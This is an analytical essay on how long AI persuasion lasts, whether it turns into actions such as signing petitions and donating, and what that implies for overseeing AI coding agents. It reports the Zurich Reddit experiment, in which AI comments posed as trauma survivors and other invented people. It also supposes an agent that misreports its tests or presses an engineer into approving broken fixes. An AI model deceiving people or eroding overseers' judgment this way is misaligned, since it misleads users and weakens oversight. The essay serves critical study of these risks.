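The follow-up also measured behavior. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional canvasser, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did. About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 and chose again. This time neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0). That interval still includes an AI lead about a third as large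 as the original. People who gave the first time might also still think well of the charity but feel they have done their part, so the result is better evidence about repeat giving than about whether people changed their minds back.

Two studies with shorter delays found no fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. Each person discussed four cases with a chatbot that argued against their rating without disclosing that it was doing so, and four with a neutral chatbot. Forty-seven returned after about two weeks. When the chatbot argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up.

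Teng and colleagues present this as an effect that grew stronger with time. But ratings of the neutral cases also fell, by 0.03 points at first and 0.20 points by the follow-up. Subtracting that drift leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times, which means about 100% was retained. Opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoers also shifted at first, but overall that effect had disappeared after two weeks, so retention can differ even between two questions about the same case. Teng and colleagues checked that the six people who dropped out had started with similar ratings, but a check on six people can't reveal much, and how far their ratings had moved before they dropped out matters more.

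The second short follow-up, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), tested whether a conversation with an AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect after 14 days was 102% of the immediate effect. But the 95% interval for the change between the two surveys ran from a loss of about half the effect to a gain of about half, so the study could have missed substantial fading. The conspiracy experiment gives much stronger evidence that an effect lasted, because its interval was far narrower relative to the effect.

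### Why retention varies

Time alone can't explain these differences, since the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted better over two months than the effect on policy attitudes did over one. The topic probably matters. After a conversation about immigration or taxes, people go back to news and friends that may push them the other way, while someone who has stopped believing the moon landing was faked may not hear about it again for months. None of these follow-ups tested that explanation, but later messages can undo persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially, and later corrections reversed the increase.

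The conspiracy conversations also addressed each person's own evidence. A specific reason for a new opinion may help someone keep it after they have mostly forgotten the conversation. By contrast, some of the GPT-4o conversations in the 2025 policy experiments relied on stories or moral values.

An early debrief may also make retention look lower than it would be for someone who never gets one, such as our engineer, because the debrief could undo some of the persuasion. Participants in the 2025 experiments were debriefed at the end of the first session, a month before the follow-up. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice mode, it debriefed participants only after a second survey one week later, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). By then, the effect on hypothetical party preferences was 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for audio clips. The card reports the immediate effects only as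 a fraction of what human speakers achieved, so these figures don't yield a retention rate.

Researchers who persuade people of a falsehood have a duty to correct it, and any survey after the correction measures its effect along with that of the persuasion. The most durable effect on a factual belief came from an AI arguing against conspiracy theories. For the engineer, we would want to know how long a false belief lasts when nobody has corrected it. None of these follow-ups measured that, which leaves a serious gap for oversight.

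### The shape of the decline

Estimating retention at other delays requires an assumption about how an effect declines. The simplest is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of what is left every day:

retention after t days = e^(−kt)

In the 2025 follow-up, retention was about 40% at 30 days, which gives k = −ln(0.40) ÷ 30, or about 0.031 per day. The half-life is ln(2) ÷ k, or about 23 days. At that rate, retention would be 81% after a week, under 2% after four and a half months and about 0.01% after ten months.

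The 2026 follow-up found that 14% of the original effect remained after a median of ten months. Even the low end of its interval, 0.4 points, is about 3% of the original effect and hundreds of times what the curve predicts. Perhaps part of the effect lasts while the rest fades. If 14% were permanent and the other 86% halved every 17 days, retention would be 40% after one month and 14% after ten. The same pattern could arise if some people kept their new view and others soon dropped it.

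This comparison is only suggestive. The two studies used different policies, participants and mostly different AI models, and the AI in the 2026 attitude experiments always used the information prompt. Tracing the curve would require following the same people through several delays, which neither study did. The donation survey at four and a half months can't add a point to the curve because it measured giving instead of attitudes. It is also easy to fit a curve with two adjustable parameters to two results.

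### When durability matters to an overseer

If an engineer reads an AI agent's explanation and approves its broken fix five minutes later, the persuasion only has to last five minutes. The fix stays in the product even after her confidence in it fades. For one-off approvals like this, studies should measure the immediate effect, even if most of it would be gone within a year.

A company could make reviewers wait before they approve important changes, so that some of the persuasion fades. On the exponential curve, a night's wait would remove only about 3% of the effect and a week's wait about 19%. The curve with a permanent part gives nearly the same figures. But these are guesses about a period that none of the follow-ups measured, since the earliest came after a week. Persuasion might drop sharply overnight and then level off. An experiment could test this by having some engineers decide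 at once and others the next morning. It would also have to record whether those who waited ran more tests, because extra testing could help even if the persuasion hadn't faded.

Other decisions stay open for months. A manager might let the agent merge small changes without review, and could withdraw that permission at any time. A research lead might become convinced that a certain kind of AI failure isn't worth studying. How long persuasion lasts matters a great deal for these decisions, and the 14% figure suggests that a single conversation has little lasting effect on average. This is mildly reassuring, but a belief that lasts three weeks can still determine a budget for the year, which people may never revisit.

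Trust in a system may also fade at a different rate from the beliefs it supported. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants reported more trust in AI if it had argued for a conspiracy theory than if it had argued against one. If that trust outlasted the false belief, a follow-up survey that measured only belief in the conspiracy theory would not detect it.

### Repeated conversations

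The engineer works with her agent every day, so each new argument can add to whatever effect remains from the last one. A follow-up survey after a single session doesn't measure this buildup. Suppose each weekly conversation adds 10 points, and 81% of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next. The effect would be about 30 points after the fourth conversation and would eventually approach 53. Real effects won't grow this neatly, because people run out of room on the scale and may get tired or wary of the arguments. Still, an effect that largely disappears within a few months could build up considerably if the conversations happen every week. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

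*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) studied 770 Italian adults, who each had four conversations, one week apart, with the same model on the same topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation). After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their initial arguments.

The paper presents a dataset without estimating persuasion, which the study's design makes difficult. It describes no control group with neutral conversations. The models were instructed to point out fallacies and had no set position to argue for, so a reported change of opinion could go in any direction. Participants rated their change of opinion only after each conversation, never just before the next, so the ratings can't separate effects that lasted the week from those of the new conversation. Of the 2,644 people who registered,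 only 814 finished all four weeks, and they may well be people who enjoy arguing with chatbots.

The trust questions are more useful because participants answered them before each conversation, so their later answers reflect trust that had lasted at least a week. The same schedule with a control group would come close to measuring the standing trust that matters for oversight.

Repeated use of AI might also change how well people judge claims on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), participants attended sessions over four weeks in which they judged whether pieces of information were true, first alone, then with an AI's help, then alone again. The AI corrected their mistakes, but their accuracy without it later in the same session fell by about 7.7 percentage points per step over the four weeks. Accuracy at the start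 of the sessions fell less, by about 3.5 points per step, and the paper suggests that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the difference. A follow-up that measured only whether people still accepted the AI's corrections would have missed this decline.

It would also miss effects on claims that never came up in the conversation. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, belief in a set of 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes later experiments with 1,514 Americans, which suggest that one conversation could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. Similarly, a good explanation in March could make the engineer readier to accept the agent's fixes in April, when she no longer remembers the explanation. To detect this, researchers could randomly vary how many persuasive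 explanations engineers receive over several weeks, then show everyone the same new fixes without explanations and count how many of the broken ones each group accepts.

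## Petitions and donations as measures of persuaded action

Researchers record actions because people don't always do what they say they will. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish participants, and one in 25 Americans, changed how they said they would vote after talking with a partisan chatbot. But David Rand, a senior author of that research, cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". Naming a party in a survey has no consequences for the participant and may be partly politeness. An engineer who approves a fix is taking an action, so experiments that record actions should resemble her situation more closely than experiments that record ratings.

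### Asking people to sign

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. Across two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, 14,779 UK adults gave 17,950 responses, because some took part in both.

Each participant received a petition chosen at random from eight (ten across the two experiments), on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organization behind it on seven-point scales, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the AI had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants were in the control group, where the AI discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

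After rating her support again, she could say whether she wished to sign. If she did, she could go on to a separate site, enter her name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. (The paper's diagram shows a separate website, but its methods section describes a pop-up inside the survey that passed the details to the petition site.)

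These steps make a signature harder to dismiss as politeness than a slider rating, since someone who only wants to seem agreeable can say yes and then abandon the form. But the steps don't rule out demand effects.

The researchers also offered several ways to give or raise money for the organization.

| Experiment | Action | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| First | Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points |
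| First | Kept a donation with the organization instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| First | Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points |
| First | Clicks, out of a possible 100, in a repetitive task that raised money | +2.3 clicks |
| Second | Signed the petition | +19.7 percentage points |
| Second | Directed 25 pence to the organization instead of elsewhere | +6.1 percentage points |

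In the second experiment, the conversation produced about 20 extra signatures per 100 people. The effects on more demanding actions look smaller. Bonus donations were only 8 pence higher per person, and the effect on clicking was not statistically significant once the child poverty petition was excluded. The units differ too much for a strict comparison, but a large effect on signing doesn't imply a large effect on actions that take money or effort.

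The second experiment had a larger effect on signing, which could be due to its newer models, new persuasion strategies or two new petitions. The strategies can't be the whole explanation, because a prompt used in both experiments raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second.

As in the attitude surveys, people may have given the AI more attention than they would outside a paid study. Simon (2026) also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

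Real petition campaigns give some reason for caution. The Italian news agency AGI, in *L’IA allunga le petizioni online, ma non porta più firme* (2026), reports a Cornell University study of 1.5 million petitions on Change.org, which introduced an AI writing tool in some countries before others. The tool made petitions longer and more alike, but no more likely to reach ten signatures. The researchers suggest that people who let AI write their petition may also put less effort into sharing it. The result doesn't contradict the experiments, because the AI never spoke to potential signers, but it does show that better access to AI needn't produce more signatures.

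### Attitudes and signatures

The more surprising result is how opinion related to action. The first experiment tested five AI models with three kinds of persuasive prompt, for a total of 15 conditions, and each condition had separate effects on support for the petition and on signing it. If attitude surveys were a good guide to action, the conditions that changed attitudes most should also have produced the most signatures.

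In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behavior was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation across them was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes may generalize poorly to behavior.

They propose that changing minds and prompting action are different tasks. Information seems to change minds, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. But the effects on signing came mostly from people who already supported the petition. Political scientists call this mobilization, as distinct from persuading the unconvinced. Someone who already thinks that farms treat pigs badly may learn nothing from the AI and still sign because it asked her to.

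Attitudes, by contrast, changed mainly among people who weren't already supporters. The researchers checked and report that the scale's upper limit doesn't explain this pattern, even though a person who starts at seven out of seven can't go any higher. The split by prior support was exploratory, so it needs confirming in an experiment designed to test it.

If the two effects come from different people, the best strategy for one need not be the best for the other. But it is unclear how strongly two correlations near zero show that the effects are unrelated.

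### How much the null result can rule out

Thousands of people took part, but each correlation compares only 15 or eight averages. A standard approximation gives the uncertainty. It first converts the correlation r to a quantity called z, whose sampling error is close to a bell curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

standard error of z = 1 ÷ √(number of conditions − 3)

For the first experiment, z is 0.050 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √12, or 0.289. The 95% interval for z is 0.050 ± 1.96 × 0.289, or −0.516 to 0.616. Converting back gives correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. The same steps work for the second experiment, and can also be used to calculate how strong a true correlation would have to be for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

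| Experiment | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval | True correlation needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Second | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 0.85 |

The intervals from both experiments include a correlation of 0.5, which would make attitude surveys a useful, if imperfect, guide to which strategies get people to act. Pooling the experiments gives a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51 that just includes 0.5. This calculation treats the conditions as independent, although many of them share a model or a prompt. However, the data count against a near-perfect relationship, which anyone using attitude shift as a stand-in for action would have to assume.

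Noise in the estimates makes a real relationship harder to see. In the second experiment, if all eight strategies had been equally good at getting signatures, chance would have produced a chi-squared statistic of about 7. The actual value was 22.4, so very roughly 7 ÷ 22.4, or 31%, of the variation between the eight estimates is noise. That would multiply a correlation by √0.69, or about 0.83. A true correlation of 0.50 would tend to show up as about 0.41, even if the researchers had measured the effects on attitudes perfectly.

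The problem is probably worse in the first experiment, which had only about 430 people in each condition. The standard error of a signing rate can be as large as 2.4 percentage points at that size. If 15 conditions were equally effective, noise alone could still produce a gap of about eight points between the highest and lowest signing rates.

The strategies also differed little in their effects on signing, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while their effects on petition support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues think the narrow range for signing suggests that the choice of strategy matters less for action than for attitudes. But it also leaves little variation in signing for attitudes to predict. Every strategy was a serious attempt to get signatures. A deliberately weak persuader might have done badly on both measures and produced a clear positive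 correlation.

We also can't infer what happens within a person from a correlation across conditions. Even if the true correlation were zero, people whose minds the AI changed might still be more likely to sign a petition than those whose minds it didn't.

### The case for separate mechanisms

The researchers also randomly assigned the prompts, so they could test the gap between attitude and action directly, beyond those two correlations, by checking whether a prompt that works well on attitudes also works well on signing. In the first experiment, prompting the AI to give facts about the issue raised petition support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasion prompts. The effects on signing were nearly equal, at about 12 points for the facts prompt and 13 for the others.

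The second experiment repeated the comparison with an analysis planned in advance. Facts about the issue were again among the best strategies for changing attitudes but were the worst for getting signatures, at 16 points compared with an average of 20 for the others. With about 1,000 people assigned to each strategy, the four-point gap is more than two standard errors even on pessimistic assumptions, so it is probably not due to chance. This is better evidence than the correlations because it compares large groups of people instead of a handful of averages.

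People's reports of how much they had learned support the same conclusion. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, reported learning correlated 0.87 with the effect on attitudes and −0.15 with the effect on signing. The same approximation gives intervals of 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39, which don't overlap. The second experiment gave almost identical correlations, 0.85 and −0.16. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who have just changed their minds may say they learned a lot when they simply feel convinced, and noise in the signing estimates would pull the correlation between learning and signing toward zero whatever its true value.

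Even the worst strategy added 16 signatures per 100 people, so I would not read these results as showing that information fails to produce action. They support only the narrower conclusion that a strategy can be unusually good at changing attitudes without being unusually good at getting signatures. The best strategy for getting signatures let the AI choose freely among all the others, including asking for a series of small commitments and helping the person plan when and how to act. It beat the next best by only 2.5 points.

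### AI against professional fundraisers

A different comparison suggests that attitudes and actions can also change together. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against human experts and found that it changed policy attitudes more than professional canvassers did. They then tested whether it could also raise more money.

One study recruited 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a control AI that discussed a neutral topic. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

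| Comparison | Extra donation per person (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI against control | 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) |
| Canvassers against control | 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6) |
| AI against canvassers | 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) |

The AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more. The first version of the paper reported that the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the revised version reports more than three times. The estimated effects were 21.3 pence for the AI and 6.6 pence for the canvassers, a ratio of 3.2, but this ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about 2 to 12. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

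The AI beat the canvassers on both attitudes and donations. One pair of persuaders can't establish a general relationship between the two effects, but the effects could be more strongly correlated across very different persuaders than across similar strategies.

The AI's instructions in this experiment, which included giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, also complicate the idea that information doesn't drive action. Information about what a pound will buy shows a person why acting now would make a difference, whereas information about why child poverty matters does not.

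The experiment can't show how much those facts contributed, because it didn't test the AI with any other strategy. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The gap was largest for helping participants plan how to act, which wasn't part of the AI's assigned strategy. The researchers acknowledge that such ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

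The canvassers may also do better in person than by typed chat. The stakes were low, since people could give at most £1, from money they had just received. The follow-up no longer detected any effect on giving.

### From a signature to an approval

An AI can ask someone to sign a petition or to approve a software fix, and both are actions. But a signature expresses a preference, as a rating on a policy slider does, so researchers can't score it as a mistake. An engineer who approves a fix is making a judgment that can be wrong, and her colleagues can hold her accountable if the program crashes again.

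Accountability might make an overseer harder to persuade to act than someone asked for an email address to sign a petition. We can't estimate how much harder from the petition and donation experiments, because none of them held participants accountable for their choices.

The pattern among prior supporters is more worrying for oversight. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an 80% chance the fix is correct, and she normally approves a fix only when she is at least 90% sure. An AI could get her approval by giving her evidence that raises her estimate to 92%. It could also leave her estimate at 80% and convince her that delay is costly and that she can always undo the change later, so that she now approves a fix she is only 75% sure of. In the second case, she has lowered her standard without changing her mind about the fix, and she will probably accept more fixes, both correct and broken.

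A survey that asked an engineer only how confident she was in a fix would detect an AI that raised her confidence, but miss one that got her to approve the fix despite her doubts. A developer who tested only beliefs might therefore clear the second AI. The opposite error is also possible. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people's confidence shifted without a detectable change in their decisions.

An experiment could separate changes in belief from changes in action by randomly assigning engineers to one of two AI reviewers, with both groups judging the same set of correct and broken fixes. One AI would only present evidence about the code, while the other would press for approval by asking for small commitments or warning against delay. The researchers would record how likely each engineer thought each fix was to be correct, and whether she approved it. If engineers with the second AI approved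 more broken fixes but gave the same estimates as the first group, the AI would have weakened oversight in a way that no measure of belief could detect.

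## The unauthorized Reddit experiment and what field settings add

The people who signed petitions or gave money in those experiments knew they were in a paid study, which may have made them more patient or agreeable than they would be at home. A field experiment tests persuasion in a place where people already argue, without visible observers. The best-known field experiment on AI persuasion did this by deceiving its subjects, and the researchers never formally published it.

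The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster publicly awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there from accounts that looked like ordinary users', without telling the forum's members or moderators.

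### How the experiment worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short anonymous draft, describes the researchers' method. An AI system first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, because the models might lack it. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three types of comment, balancing the groups by topic and readability.

For generic comments, the models saw only the post. For personalized comments, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could use these guesses. Community-aligned comments came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

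The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The experiment therefore tested a system that included selection and human review, and a chatbot's first attempt might well persuade less.

In many of the comments, the AI lied about who it was. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. In 42.9% of them, the AI claimed an identity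 for itself, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a traumatic past.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* suggests that the invented identities belonged to the personalized condition. But only about a third of posts should have been in that condition, so unless the archive is very unbalanced, some comments outside it must have used invented identities too.

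The draft gives these results:

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% (13 to 25) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% (12 to 23) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% (5 to 14) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% (2 to 3) | – | – |

This is the basis for the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans. The percentiles compare each type of AI comment with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

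Random assignment supports comparisons among the three types of AI comment, though the samples are small. Personalized comments did 1.2 points better than generic ones. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −7 to 9.5 points, so it is unclear whether profiling people helped. Training on past winners seems to have made comments less persuasive, since the community-aligned comments did about 8 points worse than the generic ones, with an interval from 0.5 to 15.

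### Which comments the rates count

The Decoder also reports a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. This is well below the rates for personalized and generic comments, but the two sets of figures cover different comments.

By the time of the draft, the researchers had commented on 1,061 posts. They excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. The draft doesn't give the size of each group, but if the three groups were equal, the published rates imply about 29, 27 and 14 deltas, or 70 in total. So the headline rates included only about half of the 137 deltas and roughly a quarter of the 1,783 comments.

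| Deltas | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 | 478 posts that remained | 14.6% |
| About 70 | 1,061 posts, assuming no deltas on the deleted ones | 6.6% |
| 137 | 1,783 comments | 7.7% |

Some of the uncounted comments were on the 583 deleted posts. The other 720 or so could be second replies in the same discussions or comments on posts that the draft doesn't cover. The researchers described the experiment as still under way when they wrote the draft. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied has 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, which suggests additional posts rather than second replies, but the archive is missing about 250 comments.

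Leaving out deleted posts is defensible, since a poster who deletes a post within minutes has little chance to award anything. It is also risky, because it removed more than half of the sample after random assignment. If people who don't intend to change their minds delete their posts sooner, those who remain are unusually easy to persuade. It is unclear from the draft whether deleted posts were left out of the human baseline in the same way.

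Even the lowest rate in the table is about 2.4 times the human baseline, so the AI comments probably earned deltas more often than the average human comment. How much more often depends heavily on which comments are counted.

Hidden accounts may have narrowed the sample further. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports 13 accounts, while Jaidka and Ahmed mention 34. The difference may be that Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34, hiding their comments from everyone else, which would leave 13. The figure of 21 comes from a weak source, a news story reposted on a forum (Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*). But it is consistent with what a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts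 before the researchers came forward.

If the researchers left out hidden comments, their rates describe only the AI accounts that got past the filters. In the draft, they also noted that no user had raised concerns about AI authorship, and took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But although users may not have noticed the accounts, Reddit's filters apparently caught many of them, perhaps because of how the accounts behaved rather than what they wrote.

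### The comparison with humans

The researchers compared their AI comments with whatever people happened to write on the forum, rather than randomly assigning posts to get an AI or a human reply. The AI comments were the best of 16 attempts and arrived early, while the human comments included hasty and late ones. The human comments also competed with many others. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses an older archive of the forum, in which posts have about 59 comments each, counting replies to other comments.

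The researchers anticipated some of these objections. They report that the results held after controlling for how soon each comment appeared after the post, and were consistent across topics and levels of readability. For the human baseline, they counted only direct replies to the post, which the forum's rules require to challenge the poster's view. They credited a reply with a delta if anyone earned one anywhere in the discussion below it, which favors the humans. Their comparison with experts partly answers the objection that the average comment is easy to beat.

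These safeguards help, but they don't replace random assignment. Controlling for timing, for example, doesn't adjust for differences in effort. The experts also chose which posts to answer, and if they prefer stubborn opponents, their success rates understate their ability. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article by academics in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, calls the study methodologically weak and lists other factors it didn't control for, including bots, trolls and the forum's reward system. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, forum members also wondered whether some of the users the AI persuaded were bots.

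In the 2026 experiments on AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned consenting participants to one or the other, a comparison the Reddit experiment lacked. The AI changed policy attitudes 1.4 to 2.7 times as much as humans did, depending on the human group. These results can't be used to correct the Reddit figure, because points on a slider and deltas are different units. But they suggest that much of the three-to-sixfold advantage on Reddit could come from comparing a carefully selected AI comment with ordinary human ones.

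The invented identities also make the result harder to interpret. Readers reasonably give more weight to a stranger's claims about trauma if she says she counsels trauma patients, so some of the AI's success may have come from this kind of false testimony rather than from its arguments. Nobody outside the team can separate the two effects within each condition, because the public archive doesn't show which comments were generic, personalized or community-aligned.

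A coding agent has no reason to pose as a trauma counselor, but it can misreport its own work. It might tell an engineer that it ran the full set of tests when it ran only two. She would be relying on its word about what it had done, much as the forum's users relied on what the supposed counselor told them.

### What a delta measures

The delta has some clear strengths as a measure. The poster picked the topic, cares enough about it to argue in public, and awards the delta without prompting from a researcher. Awarding a delta also means admitting to the whole forum that one has reconsidered, which rating a policy at 55 instead of 45 on a slider does not require.

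But people can award deltas for fairly small changes of view. The draft reproduces a slightly edited discussion in which a poster argues that teachers of high-demand subjects should earn more. One critic asks why schools shouldn't raise pay for all teachers. The poster calls this a good argument, agrees that all teachers should earn enough to prevent a shortage, and awards a delta. Someone could accept that point and still think physics teachers should earn more than English teachers.

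Awarding a delta is also a social act. People come to r/ChangeMyView to have their views challenged, and a delta is a polite way to thank someone for the effort. Researchers can't cause a demand effect if nobody knows they are there, but the forum creates its own by rewarding members for seeming open-minded. There is also error in the other direction, because some posters surely change their minds and choose not to announce it. Without private ratings before and after the exchange, we can't tell which error is larger. We also can't tell how far a view moved or whether it moved back the next day.

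As a measure of oversight risk, deltas have the same serious gap as policy sliders, because nobody checked whether posters were right to change their minds. Most posts concern values or policy, and the researchers didn't score the AI's factual claims, so the study provides no evidence about false acceptance.

### The ethics dispute and the missing evidence

The university had reviewed the plan. According to Research Live, the researchers applied in April 2024 with a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political discussion. One of its four studies involved AI agents in online forums. The faculty's ethics committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

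The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers contacted its moderators only in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators told the community on April 26. According to the article in Pursuit, the researchers never sought approval for their switch to personalized arguments. Their prompt for profiling people, which 404 Media published in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

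The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that it had also harmed the forum, since members may no longer trust that they are talking to people. If she is right, readers would be warier in a repeat of the experiment, and the results might differ.

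The university formally warned the project's leader but declined to block publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

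That decision respects the people they deceived, but it also leaves a short draft that was never peer reviewed as the only report of the results. A referee would have asked for the size of each group, the figures behind the timing analysis, and an account of the deleted posts and hidden accounts. A referee would probably also have questioned the draft's claim that its best result comes close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. Because the dataset was withdrawn, outsiders can study what the AI wrote but can't recalculate how well it worked.

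### Tests on archived posts

The moderators objected to the deception rather than to research in general. They pointed to OpenAI, which, according to Retraction Watch, had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. No forum member was an unwitting subject in that test.

In an offline test of this kind, a model writes a reply to an old post, and raters compare it with the replies that people wrote at the time. This fixes several problems with the Zurich study. The human and AI replies answer the same post, nobody deletes anything partway through, and researchers can repeat the test on each new model. If the archive is old enough, they can also be sure that people wrote the human replies. *I understand your perspective* uses an archive that contains only discussions from before 2016, years before chatbots could have written them.

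However, the person who wrote the original post never sees the AI's reply, so they can't award it a delta for changing their mind. Raters can only judge how persuasive the reply seems, which Noels and colleagues count as a proxy for persuasion. Unlike live posts, old archives may also have been in a model's training data, including which replies won a delta. This is plausible because OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit's content.

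An offline test can show whether a model writes better arguments than people did on the same question, but not whether anyone outside a study would read them and reconsider their views.

### Field research with consent

In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) write that controlled studies are precise but unrealistic, while interventions on live platforms capture real behavior but can raise ethical and legal problems. They propose running experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own apps and feeds. People who choose a research app could agree to an experiment in advance and then use the network as they normally would.

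Since 2025, researchers have published studies that cover parts of what the Zurich team attempted, but with participants' consent. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) tested persuasion by humans rather than AI. After participants agreed to take part, researchers encouraged them to follow new political creators on their real social media accounts during the 2024 US election.

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), a different group at the University of Zurich, also used a less sensitive design. They had groups of four or five people discuss AI in healthcare for ten minutes in a chatroom. In some groups, a bot raised arguments that nobody had mentioned. In the second of their two experiments, with 2,611 people, groups with a bot labeled "Moderator" voiced an average of 17.4 distinct arguments, compared with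 16.6 when the bot was labeled "AI Moderator" and 15.4 with no bot. The difference between the two labels was not statistically significant.

This result is relevant to the Reddit researchers' claim that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible, because people took up the bot's arguments even though it was openly labeled as a bot. But people can voice an argument without being persuaded by it, and the experiment took place in a purpose-built chatroom, not on a live forum. No study seems to have tested AI persuasion on a forum like r/ChangeMyView with participants' consent.

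The Reddit researchers hid two things, that a study was under way and that an AI was writing. Hiding the study is what makes behavior more natural. Hiding the AI makes the setting less like oversight, because an engineer knows that her coding agent is an AI. A field study for her purposes would need only the first kind of secrecy, and even that could come with consent. A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch story suggested asking forum members beforehand whether they would accept this type of deception in general, without telling them when it would happen. (The reader expected them to refuse.)

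### Whether any of it resembles technical review

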